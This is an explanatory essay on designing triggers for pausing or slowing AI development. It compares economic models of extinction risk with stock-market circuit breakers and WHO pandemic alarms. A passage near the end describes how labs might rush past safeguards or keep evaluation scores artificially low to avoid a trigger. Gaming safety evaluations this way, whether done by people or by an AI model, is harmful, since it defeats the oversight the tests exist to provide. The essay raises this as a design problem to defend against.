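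The risk of losing the lead to China can raise the threshold for acting in two ways. First, it adds to the cost of a slowdown if one believes the world would be worse off with China ahead. Suppose a slowdown raises the chance of China taking the lead by 2 percentage points, and the harm would be 50. This adds 1 to the cost and raises the threshold in the original example from 10% to 20%. Second, a slowdown averts less of the loss if Chinese labs would soon create the same danger. If it averted only a twentieth of the loss instead of a tenth, the threshold would double again, to 40%.

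Lifland and Amodei draw opposite conclusions from this competition. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the US is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, the US would resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing. Under this plan, the US would give up part of its lead for a chance at a deal that would avert far more of the danger than it could alone. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely China is to agree.

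A time limit would cap the losses from a false alarm. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends pauses in which a single lab moves its researchers to alignment or existing products, then resumes if nobody else follows. A group of countries could set a similar condition and would then lose only the weeks it had agreed to risk. However, Irving warns that conditional promises are hard for companies to keep, because they have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others are responding.

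### A surge after the slowdown

Stopping training doesn't necessarily stop companies from making chips or looking for better algorithms. If labs' computing power doubles each year, the first training run after a one-year pause could be twice as large as the last one before it. Labs would make in one step an increase they would otherwise have made gradually, with less chance to notice problems. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (Stephen McAleese, 2022) lists this "hardware overhang" among the factors that could make delay more dangerous, and Bostrom gives a similar warning.

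In the forum thread *yams's shortform*, yams calls this argument almost indefensible because AI progress has itself greatly accelerated chip manufacturing. Another example from the thread is the attempts to build and restart nuclear power plants because of nearby data centres. If AI progress creates the demand for chips and power plants, slowing that progress should slow their construction too. This is likely to be true of a long slowdown, but in one that lasts a few months, companies would mostly carry on with chips and buildings they had already ordered.

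These harms partly offset each other. If investors lose interest, they will stop paying for new chips, and the surge will be smaller. If a surge does happen, labs will catch up quickly, which shortens the delay to medicine and growth. Critics who add up the worst case for each harm would therefore overstate the total. A rule could also limit the surge by making labs increase the size of their training runs in stages after a slowdown.

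### Whether people would believe the next alarm

Bostrom fears that pausing too early would seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more. People who called for a pause could also lose credibility if nobody listened and no catastrophe followed.

Research on weather warnings has found mixed evidence for this "cry wolf" effect. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes in the United States killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. But the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents after two hurricane evacuation orders in the Carolinas in 1996 and found that the first order, a false alarm, had little effect on whether people left after the second.

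The effect could be weaker for AI labs than for households, because labs have more information about why an alarm was wrong and can better see that acting on it was still reasonable. It could also be stronger, because labs lose far more money in a slowdown than a family does by leaving home for two days, which gives them a reason to use any false alarm as an argument against the next one.

Even a moderate loss of trust can matter. Suppose the next alarm has a 50% chance of being right. Following it would prevent a loss of 5 on average and cause a loss of 1, for a net gain of 4. If a false alarm today lowers the chance that labs follow the next one from 80% to 60%, it causes an extra expected loss of 0.8 (20% of 4). This would raise today's threshold from 10% to about 17%. First steps that cause little disruption are attractive for this reason as well, because people are less likely to resent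 a false alarm that did not disrupt them much.

Other harms depend on how governments carry out the slowdown. Bostrom mentions that an exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, where there is less public oversight, and that enforcement could require a powerful system of control. These risks are reasons to design a slowdown carefully and to require stronger evidence for one that needs heavy enforcement.

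### What a missed alarm costs

A missed alarm could lead to anything from a damaging cyberattack to human extinction. Researchers would also lose time they could have used to make the models safer, though how much safer is one of the least certain numbers in the calculation.

Bostrom assumes that extra time is most valuable just after a lab has built a system with human-level abilities, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them. In several of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, then 25% a year for one year, then 5% a year for five years. On these figures, a pause removes 30% of the risk in the first three and a half months, 48% in the first 16 months and 60% in the first six years, so half of the benefit of a six-year pause comes in its first few months.

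Even the harm from delaying medicine would not outweigh a benefit that large. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 19 million people would die in those first months, or 0.22% of the world's population. If AI would have saved them all, and the danger is that everyone dies, the pause still prevents more deaths on average than it causes when the risk of extinction is above about 0.7%. Counting the pause's other downsides would raise that threshold, which also depends on rates of safety progress that Bostrom assumed.

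Lifland doubts that one or two years would be enough to work out, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI systems did much of the research. If he is right, a short slowdown by itself would reduce the danger only a little. People who are very worried about AI may therefore have less reason to want a brief slowdown than people who are moderately worried, unless they expect it to lead to a longer one.

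### How much risk economists' models accept

Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. An American consumes about $40,000 a year, and economists put the value of a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six years of consumption. Let δ be the yearly chance that AI causes extinction, v the value of a year of life in years of consumption, and g the rate of growth with AI. It is worth continuing with AI as long as:

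δ × v < g

With growth of 10% and a 1% yearly chance of extinction, the left side is 6%, so continuing is worthwhile. With a 2% chance, the left side is 12%, so stopping immediately is best. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", but they show how a small change in the estimate can reverse the decision.

Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so even at a 1% risk they should eventually stop, when v reaches 10. The timing depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to them, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, people should continue for 40 years, which carries a 33% chance of extinction and would make them 55 times richer if they survived. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would have taken a 4% chance of extinction and would be 57% richer if they survived.

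In a second model, society either takes the whole risk at once or never uses the technology. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting, depending on what people would gain if AI turned out well.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption immediately | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

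Money alone justifies little risk when γ is 2 or 3, because even unlimited wealth adds a limited amount of value to a life that is already comfortable. Longer lives justify much more risk, because extra years don't lose value the way extra money does. The case for hurrying therefore depends much more on medical advances than on economic growth.

These results don't give the cost of a false alarm, because a slowdown only postpones the benefits. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be reduced. Houlden (2024) extended the model to cover pauses in a forum post also called *The AI Dilemma*. After correcting an error in the code, Houlden reported in 2025 that some pauses were worthwhile. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and would accept less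 risk than the table suggests.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied the value of waiting to learn in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). As Jones summarises their result, delaying adoption of a technology with large benefits and large harms can be best if the harms are partly irreversible. In their model, society gradually learns whether a disaster is coming, and should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as the danger looks less likely. Faster growth can be a reason to adopt more slowly, because a more productive technology can also do more damage. The model supports a slowdown only if people learn something during it, and some dangers may become visible only through use.

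### Bostrom's model of the best time to launch

Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. He supposes that they have 40 more years to live on average, and that superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years if it went well. If the only choices were to launch it now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

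In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom then allows a delay, during which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 8 months when it starts at 20% and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%. If research reduces the risk by only 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately in both cases, because waiting achieves so little. The best delay is longer in some versions of the model that give distant years less weight. Overall, Bostrom advises moving quickly until the technology exists and then being ready to pause briefly before full use.

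One assumption in the model makes waiting look more harmful than it is. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. Putting 0.75% into the same formula changes the best delay in the first example from 8 months to about 11 years. That is too long, because more people would die each year as the population aged, but the lower rate is more realistic for the first few years.

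In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the paper on broader grounds. He describes it as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Much of this disagreement is about whose loss counts. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) considers the survival of humanity instead of individuals and assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If research reduces the AI risk by a tenth each year, waiting is worthwhile until that risk has fallen to about 1%. At the same rate of research, people who care only about their own lifespan should launch when the AI risk is about 19% under Bostrom's death rate, or about 6% under the actual death rate.

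Bostrom also modelled what happens when testers can learn how dangerous a system is, which is the part of his work closest to the question of triggers. Tests improved the outcome in all eight of his scenarios. In one, they increased the average delay from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduced the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, they shortened the delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and in his model the time saved outweighed the slightly higher risk. The gains were small, at most 3.6%, partly because he assumed that the tests were infrequent and not very sensitive. His results still support basing the decision on evidence instead of fixing a date in advance, if the people in charge are willing to act on what the tests show.

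### Whether a slowdown could be undone

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the stakes of overregulating AI "minuscule" compared with those of underregulating it. Future generations could decide whether to resume development after a halt, whereas extinction would be permanent. Grace also thinks a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, since people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is as valuable as its supporters believe.

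Some reply that a missed opportunity can also be permanent. wolajacy believes that superintelligence would never arrive if labs paused now, and considers this worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Bostrom describes how a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone choosing it. Each time the date to resume arrives, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer, particularly if they are neither old nor ill. He expects competition would usually prevent this, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad powers.

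Under the decision rule, the threshold for a slowdown depends heavily on this dispute. Suppose that never resuming would cost 50, half as much as the catastrophe. If a slowdown has a 1% chance of becoming permanent, its expected cost rises from 1 to 1.5, and the threshold rises from 10% to 15%. If the chance is 10%, the threshold is 60%. At 18% or more, a slowdown would not be worthwhile even if the danger were certain. Grace's conclusion therefore requires the chance of a permanent stop to be small, not just smaller than the chance of catastrophe.

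The risk that a short slowdown becomes permanent is probably small. OpenAI resumed training after two weeks, AISI restarted most of its tests within weeks, and the 737 MAX flew again after 20 months. In all three cases, powerful organisations wanted to resume and knew roughly what they had to fix. A global ban with strict enforcement and no agreed way to end it would be much more likely to last, since no competitor could force a decision on whether to lift it. Such a ban therefore needs stronger evidence than a stop of a few weeks that ends automatically unless someone makes the case for extending it.

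## What can be learned from trading halts in financial markets?

Since 1988, American stock exchanges have had trading halts that start and end automatically. One rule pauses trading in a single stock and another halts the whole market, so the exchanges' records show what happens when many stocks are paused separately and when all trading stops at once.

The market-wide rule is based on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) explains that the halts are for falls so severe that they "may exhaust market liquidity", meaning that sellers can no longer find enough buyers. If the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, every exchange stops trading for 15 minutes. If the fall reaches 13%, they stop for another 15 minutes. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither can start after 3:25 p.m. If the fall reaches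 20%, the exchanges close until the next day.

The rule for single stocks, called Limit Up-Limit Down, sets a price band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band extends 5% above and below that average for most of the day. If the price stays at either edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for at least five minutes.

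### A thousand separate halts or one for everyone

On 24 August 2015, after Chinese shares had fallen 8.5% overnight, American exchanges paused trading in individual securities 1,278 times, compared with 39 on a typical day. These figures come from *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, a review for the New York Stock Exchange by Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016). The S&P 500 fell by at most 5.3%, according to Bloomberg's *Stock trading in U.S. will pause* (2015), so there was no market-wide halt.

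Most of the pauses had a common cause. Exchange-traded products, mainly funds that hold a basket of stocks and trade like a single stock, accounted for 1,061 of the 1,278 pauses. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission found that a fund was more likely to pause if its price usually moved with the S&P 500. They also attribute the pauses to a surge in trading and a shortage of willing buyers and sellers.

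The safeguards made matters worse. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that rules meant to prevent a crash kept nearly half the stocks that the funds held from trading when the NYSE opened. Without those prices, traders struggled to tell what the funds were worth. The price bands were also twice as wide for the first 15 minutes, so a price could fall 10% before 9:45 but recover only 5% at a time afterwards. As a result, more than 60% of the day's pauses interrupted rising prices. A slowdown in AI could have a similar fault if it stopped all training, including the retraining a lab needed to make a dangerous model safer.

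Wilson and colleagues suggested studying a market-wide halt that would start when enough individual securities had paused. This resembles a rule that slows every AI lab once several have had to stop. One argument for such a halt is that a stock index becomes less reliable when many of its stocks aren't trading. But a simple count of pauses would have been misleading one day in 2015, when 79 securities paused at least five times each and accounted for 552 of the pauses. By 10:54 that morning the S&P 500 was down only 2.2%, so a market-wide halt would probably have been unnecessary.

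In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, trading halted across the whole market four times in ten days. The exchanges later reviewed these halts in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). On 9 and 12 March, the S&P 500 fell 7% within six minutes of opening, and on 16 March it did so in one second. On 18 March the halt came just before 1 p.m. The index fell further after every halt, but its largest total fall in a day, 12.2% on 16 March, did not reach the 13% level.

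The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without harming it. Quoted prices became steadier after trading resumed, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. However, the group's members, exchanges and advisers from large trading firms, were judging a rule they helped to run, and prices might have become steadier without the halts. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" before the halts and said the market would probably have been fine without them (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found mixed effects: prices were more volatile just after trading resumed, but investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen furthest.

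### Why the thresholds kept changing

The market-wide rule dates from the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% in a day. Trading broke down in places because exchanges and brokers could not handle the orders. A presidential task force, quoted by the MWCB Working Group, concluded that exchanges should agree on coordinated halts in advance instead of waiting for chaos to stop the market.

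Regulators and exchanges have changed the thresholds three times since then:

| In force from | First halt | Second halt | Third halt | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points (12%) | 400 points (19%) | none | The 1987 crash |
| 1997 | 350 points (5.4%) | 550 points (8.5%) | none | The Dow had risen, so the old limits had become too tight |
| 1998 | 10% | 20% | 30% | The market closed early after a 7% fall in 1997 |
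| 2013 | 7% | 13% | 20% | A 9% fall in 2010 caused no halt |

The first thresholds were set in points, and nobody adjusted them as share prices rose. By 1996 a 250-point fall was only 4.1% of the Dow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*. Exchanges raised the limits the next year, but a fall of 350 points, or 4.5%, on 27 October 1997 still caused the first market-wide halt. The Dow fell another 200 points within 24 minutes of trading resuming, and the exchanges closed for the day. SEC staff pointed out that the Dow had fallen by 4.5% on 11 earlier days since 1945. The SEC then approved much higher limits, meant for "a severe one-day decline of historic proportions", in the words of the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*.

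Those limits proved too high in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow dropped about 9% and rebounded within minutes. The fall also began after 2:30 p.m., when the rule no longer allowed a halt at 10%. In response, regulators lowered the thresholds, allowed halts until 3:25 p.m. and introduced pauses for single stocks.

Regulators loosened the trading-halt rule after a false alarm and tightened it after a missed one. People setting a threshold for AI should expect to make similar corrections, but they will have fewer cases to learn from, and a missed alarm could do much more damage. They should also expect fixed numbers to become outdated. The Dow limits became tighter over time, but a fixed limit on training computation would become looser each year as labs find ways to build more capable models with the same computation.

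### The Chinese rule that lasted four days

China introduced its own market-wide halts on 1 January 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5% in a day, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

On the first day of trading, 4 January, the index fell 5% and trading halted from 13:12 to 13:27, according to *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016), a notice from the Hong Kong exchange, HKEX. The loss then reached 7% and the market closed. On 7 January the first halt lasted from 9:42 to 9:57, according to HKEX, and the market closed for the day one minute after reopening. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

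Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) reported that the regulator's spokesman said the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the slump, but that its "negative effect" had outweighed its positive one. Share prices had other reasons to fall. A six-month ban on share sales by major shareholders was about to expire, according to *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), a bulletin from BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland.

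Still, the rule had two obvious design faults. One was that the first threshold was too low for such a volatile market. BOFIT notes that it would have stopped trading 20 times in the summer of 2015 alone, whereas the S&P 500 fell 7% within a day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021. The Chinese authorities could have found this problem by applying the rule to past prices. Designers of an AI trigger could likewise apply it to past test results and incidents to see how often it would have started a slowdown and whether they would have wanted one.

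The other fault was that the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt investors knew that the market might soon close for the day. American regulators faced the same problem in 1997, when their two thresholds were less than three percentage points apart. The current American rule has three thresholds, with gaps of six and seven percentage points between them.

### How a halt can bring itself on

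Traders may hurry to sell before a halt and so cause it. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose the market is down 6.5% and will halt at 7%. Five large investors don't want to be stuck with their shares during a halt. The first will sell if the fall reaches 6.5%, the second at 6.6%, and so on up to 6.9%, and each sale pushes the market down by another 0.1 percentage points. The first sale prompts the second, and so on until the fifth triggers the halt. Without a halt to avoid, none of the five would have sold.

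*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in theory that halts could increase price swings by making people trade earlier. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compared a model market with and without a halt rule. In this model, investors can't react to news during a halt, so owning shares becomes riskier as a halt approaches. Some investors sell, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers. The lower price makes a halt more likely, which puts more pressure on those who still own shares. Halts in the model can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of the trading is irrational speculation and how much is sensible risk-sharing.

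Chen and colleagues then looked for these effects in contracts that track the S&P 500, using data from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, volatility rose at an increasing rate, further falls became more likely and trading increased. This fits the model, though falling markets also tend to become more volatile for other reasons.

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group found no magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell as prices approach a halt threshold, at either 7% or 13%. The S&P 500 fell no more than 6.07% on 11 March 2020, and its fall on 16 March stopped short of 13%. The group also argued that because prices kept falling after the 7% halts, the threshold had little to do with how far they fell. But this doesn't rule out a rush before the halts. Three of the four halts also came within minutes of the market opening, after bad news overnight, which left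 little time for a rush.

The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) provides better evidence against the effect. It studied detailed trading records from the same month and found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. In 2015, however, some professional traders were less willing to buy because they feared a market-wide halt, which might have forced them to keep the shares longer than planned. Wilson and colleagues list this among several reasons buyers were scarce that morning. Holding back can therefore also push prices down if the traders holding back would otherwise have bought.

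The evidence from the United States and China is easier to reconcile if the strength of the effect depends on the length of the halt. A 15-minute halt is a small risk for most investors, but a halt until the next day is a larger one. The Chinese market fell quickly towards a threshold that would close it for the day. The American market has not come close to a 20% fall in one day since the halt rules began in 1988, so the MWCB Working Group drew no conclusion about that threshold. The length of a halt matters for AI because a slowdown would last for weeks or months.

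### What an AI slowdown could borrow

*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares some market crashes to bank runs, because investors rush to sell when others are selling. An investor who waits alone may lose money, but a trading halt makes everyone wait, so nobody falls behind. Similarly, an AI lab that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals, so labs could benefit from stopping together.

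The main advantage of fixed thresholds and automatic action is that nobody has to decide during a crisis whether the news is bad enough to act on. On 16 March 2020 the exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities after one second of trading. A committee of rival firms would have taken much longer, and some of its members would have lost money by agreeing to a halt.

Market-wide trading halts in the US are triggered by falls in the S&P 500, which is updated every second by a well-understood method. AI evaluations, by contrast, take weeks and have wide margins of error, and it could take two quarters to be fairly sure that progress had doubled in speed. An automatic rule would work best for a result that needs little interpretation, such as a score well above the threshold on an agreed test. It would work less well for an incident, where investigators first have to find out what the model did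 and why.

Chen thinks even stock market regulators should look for direct evidence of disorderly trading rather than rely on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests that basing halts on volatility instead of price would weaken the magnet effect. An AI rule could likewise combine a capability score with evidence of misbehaviour or weak safeguards. That would prevent some false alarms but give labs more grounds to dispute a slowdown.

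Graded steps like those in trading halts could also work for AI development if the thresholds are far enough apart. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have recently risen by about 16.6 points a year. At that rate, the frontier would take about six weeks to move between thresholds set 2 points apart. If the first step gave outside testers six weeks to examine a model, the frontier could reach the second threshold before they had finished. With thresholds 6 points apart, the labs would have more than four months between steps.

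The fixed length of a trading halt is harder to copy in an AI slowdown. A 15-minute halt ends whether or not the market has calmed down, and a mistaken one does little harm. A false alarm in AI would do far more, and a dangerous model doesn't become safer with time alone. Even in markets, a fixed length can be too short. Many securities paused repeatedly in 2015 because five minutes was not long enough for buyers and sellers to agree on a price, and Wilson and colleagues recommended extending each pause until buy and sell orders were closer to balance. An AI slowdown would similarly need a condition for resuming development as well as a time limit.

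The largest difference between trading halts and an AI slowdown is who can enforce them. The SEC approves the halt rules for every American stock exchange, and no exchange may keep trading during a halt to win business from the others. No authority has that power over AI labs in different countries.

Coordination can be difficult even within one country. Different agencies regulate the stock market and the Chicago exchange where investors trade S&P 500 futures. In March 2020, the Chicago exchange's staff learned of each halt in stock trading on a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand about a minute later, by which time people had traded about 4,400 contracts. The exchange also limited overnight falls to 5% until that October, when it raised the limit to match the 7% threshold for stocks. AI labs that each write their own thresholds are likely to have larger mismatches.

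Exchanges find some of these problems by rehearsing. They test the halt system four times a year, and each exchange must join at least two of the tests. In 2019, while preparing for the first test of how to reopen after a 20% fall, they discovered that they had planned to reopen in different ways. AI labs could also rehearse a slowdown by saving a training run and stopping it, showing an outside evaluator that it had stopped, and restarting it without losing work.

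### Would labs rush to finish before a slowdown?

Nobody has observed how labs behave near an industry-wide trigger, because none exists. An example shows why they might rush. Suppose when any lab's model crosses a threshold, every lab must stop training for six months, but labs may sell models they have already finished. One lab expects a rival to cross the threshold in three months. Its own next model will take four months with careful testing, or two and a half if it tests less carefully.

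Without the rule, cutting corners would save a lab a month and a half. With the rule, a careful lab would have to stop after three months with a month of work left, and would finish after ten months. A lab that cut corners would finish after two and a half months, so rushing would save seven and a half months, five times as much as without the rule. If the rushed model itself crossed the threshold, the slowdown would also start sooner for everyone, as with the magnet effect.

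The temptation to cut corners depends on how long the stop lasts. If it lasted only two weeks, the careful lab would finish in month four and a half, and cutting corners would gain it two months, not much more than it would gain without any rule. A short first step would therefore give labs less reason to rush, just as a 15-minute halt seems to disturb traders less than a closed market does.

A rule could also remove most of the reward for rushing by covering recently finished models. If labs had to wait until the slowdown ended to sell any model finished in the three months before it began, the hurried model would reach customers in month nine and the careful one in month ten, so cutting corners would gain only one month. The rule could exempt models that had passed an outside review, to avoid penalising a lab that had finished its model on time and tested it properly. Inspectors would need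 access to training records, or a lab could claim to have finished a model earlier than it did.

A trigger that slows only the lab that crosses it gives each lab a reason to keep its own score below the threshold. A trader can do little to stop the S&P 500 from falling 7%, which would halt trading, but a lab can lower its score by testing its model half-heartedly. A rule for single labs therefore needs testers who can detect an artificially low score. An industry-wide rule also needs them to watch for a sudden rush by labs as the frontier nears the threshold.

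## What can be learned from pandemic alarms and precautionary pauses?

Stock exchanges can halt trading automatically because everyone can see how far an index has fallen, but public health officials often have to raise an alarm before they know how many people are ill or how many will die. Anyone judging an AI incident is in a similar position, so past disease alarms are a useful guide to how people decide on incomplete evidence.

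### An easy test for reporting and a harder one for declaring

The International Health Regulations, a legal agreement with 197 parties, contain one test for reporting an outbreak and another for declaring an emergency. The form for reporting, WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*, asks a government four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
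- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing the event. The government must report a few diseases, such as SARS, whatever the answers.

The test for an emergency is stricter. According to WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a "public health emergency of international concern" is an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The definition sets no numerical threshold. WHO's Director-General decides whether an outbreak meets it, normally after hearing from a committee of outside experts, and then issues recommendations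 that no country has to follow.

AI labs could adopt a version of the reporting test. A lab might have to notify an outside body within a day if an incident met two of four conditions: it was serious, the lab hadn't predicted it from its tests, other labs' models might do the same, or it affected people outside the lab. The attack on Hugging Face would have qualified. The threshold for reporting can be low because a mistaken report does little harm.

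### 2009 and 2014: too much alarm, then too little

WHO declared its first international emergency in April 2009, over a new H1N1 influenza virus known as swine flu. On 11 June it declared a pandemic, the top phase on a separate six-phase scale. That phase depended on how widely the virus was spreading, not on how ill it made people. The virus spread around the world but killed far fewer people than planners had feared. Some governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic, and millions of doses went unused, as KFF, a health policy organisation, notes.

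Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger to benefit vaccine makers. An outside review found no evidence of this, according to CIDRAP's *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response*. But Medical Xpress (2011) reported that the reviewers called the phases "needlessly complex" and criticised WHO for keeping its expert advisers' names secret and mishandling their possible conflicts of interest. WHO kept the names secret to protect the advisers from pressure, but this made the accusations harder to answer.

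The review's final report, in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), explains that many governments thought it better to "err on the side of safety" when the potential harm was serious. That was reasonable in June 2009, when nobody could be sure how deadly the virus would be. The mistake was to let a measure of spread trigger spending that was worthwhile only if the disease was also severe. A capability score also measures only part of what determines harm, which is another reason to require evidence about behaviour or safeguards before an expensive slowdown.

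WHO made the opposite mistake in 2014. Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola in March, but WHO didn't declare an emergency until 8 August, when West African countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths. Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press showed that WHO officials had discussed a declaration in June and worried that it would anger the affected countries, damage their economies and disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people, and an independent panel called the delay unjustifiable. It is uncertain how many lives an earlier declaration would have saved, since a declaration doesn't by itself supply doctors or money.

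Some observers think the criticism WHO received after 2009 also made it hesitate. If so, a false alarm can make the people who raise alarms more cautious, as well as the people who hear them. Like the officials who worried about angering the affected countries, an AI regulator that depends on a lab's cooperation has a reason to wait before raising an alarm.

### The divided committee of January 2020

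WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 to consider a new coronavirus in China, and its members could not agree on whether to declare an emergency. Several thought it was too early, and they complained that the rules allowed only a full emergency declaration or none. The committee met again on 30 January, and WHO declared an emergency that day. Between the meetings, confirmed cases had risen from about 580 to more than 7,800, partly because China was testing more people.

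An independent panel later judged that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting. But it found that many countries did essentially nothing after the declaration and acted only when WHO used the word "pandemic" on 11 March, according to Scoop's *The Amended International Health Regulations And INB*. At that time the word had no legal meaning under the regulations. Governments' failure to respond therefore caused a delay of up to six weeks, compared with one week from the committee's disagreement.

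The disagreement strengthened calls for an intermediate alert, which WHO could issue before an outbreak became an emergency. Devex's *Will new global health rules help make the world safer* reports that a review committee had warned that such an alert would not make countries follow WHO's advice. Member states rejected the idea and added a higher level instead. Since September 2025, WHO has been able to declare a "pandemic emergency" when an infectious disease meets all four of these conditions:

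- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
- it requires rapid, equitable and more closely coordinated international action, involving the whole of government and society

The words "at high risk" let WHO act on a forecast, before hospitals are full. That makes a missed alarm less likely but leaves more room for disagreement, because experts who agree on the number of cases can still disagree about the risk. The new level is also weakened because eleven countries, including the United States, have rejected the amendments, and WHO's recommendations remain advice even for the others.

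The experience of 2020 suggests that agreeing on an alarm for AI achieves little unless the labs also agree on what each of them will do when it sounds. An intermediate alarm level would be more useful if it required its own action, such as giving outside testers access to a model, than if it only signaled concern.

### Acting before the committee met

WHO used the amended rules in May 2026 for an outbreak of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The Director-General declared an international emergency on 17 May, after consulting both governments but before convening the expert committee, and cited the need for urgent action. WHO (2026) notes that no Director-General had previously declared an emergency before convening the committee. The committee met two days after the declaration and agreed with it.

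Laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in the DRC's Ituri Province and two in Uganda, compared with more than a thousand when WHO acted in 2014. Ituri also had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives reasons to believe the outbreak was much larger than the confirmed figures. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and the two patients in Uganda had no apparent link to each other. Health workers had died, and no approved vaccine or treatment existed for this species of the virus. By 20 May the DRC had 51 confirmed cases.

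WHO corrected its statement the same day, because a reported case in the capital, Kinshasa, had turned out to be negative. The decision didn't depend on that case. An AI alarm should also hold up if one piece of evidence turns out to be wrong. Investigators could test this by removing each piece in turn and checking whether the rest still justified acting. They could also consider, as WHO did, what the known cases imply about the unknown ones. If a lab examines 13 suspicious transcripts and finds a serious problem in eight, it should expect to find more.

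WHO judged that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency, and its response varied with the danger. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) rated the risk very high for the DRC, high for Uganda and the surrounding region, and low elsewhere. WHO gave the affected countries long lists of measures, while distant countries mainly had to prepare for travellers who might be ill. It advised against suspending flights, partly because travel bans push people towards unmonitored border crossings. Avoiding bans also makes governments less afraid to report an outbreak.

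Such recommendations expire after three months unless WHO renews them. The committee met again in August, when the outbreak was still an emergency but not a pandemic emergency, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). WHO updated its recommendations again in November. The early declaration had not ended the epidemic, but the expiry date required WHO to re-examine the evidence regularly instead of leaving old measures in place by default.

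### Restrictions that switch on and off

In March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London tested a rule that would start and end restrictions at fixed numbers of new intensive-care cases. *Report 9* (2020) simulated the coronavirus epidemic in Great Britain over two years. In one version, social distancing and school closures began when intensive-care units diagnosed more than 100 new cases in a week, and stopped when the number fell below 50. Cases then rose again until they passed 100, and the restrictions returned. In the simulation, the measures were in force about two-thirds of the time.

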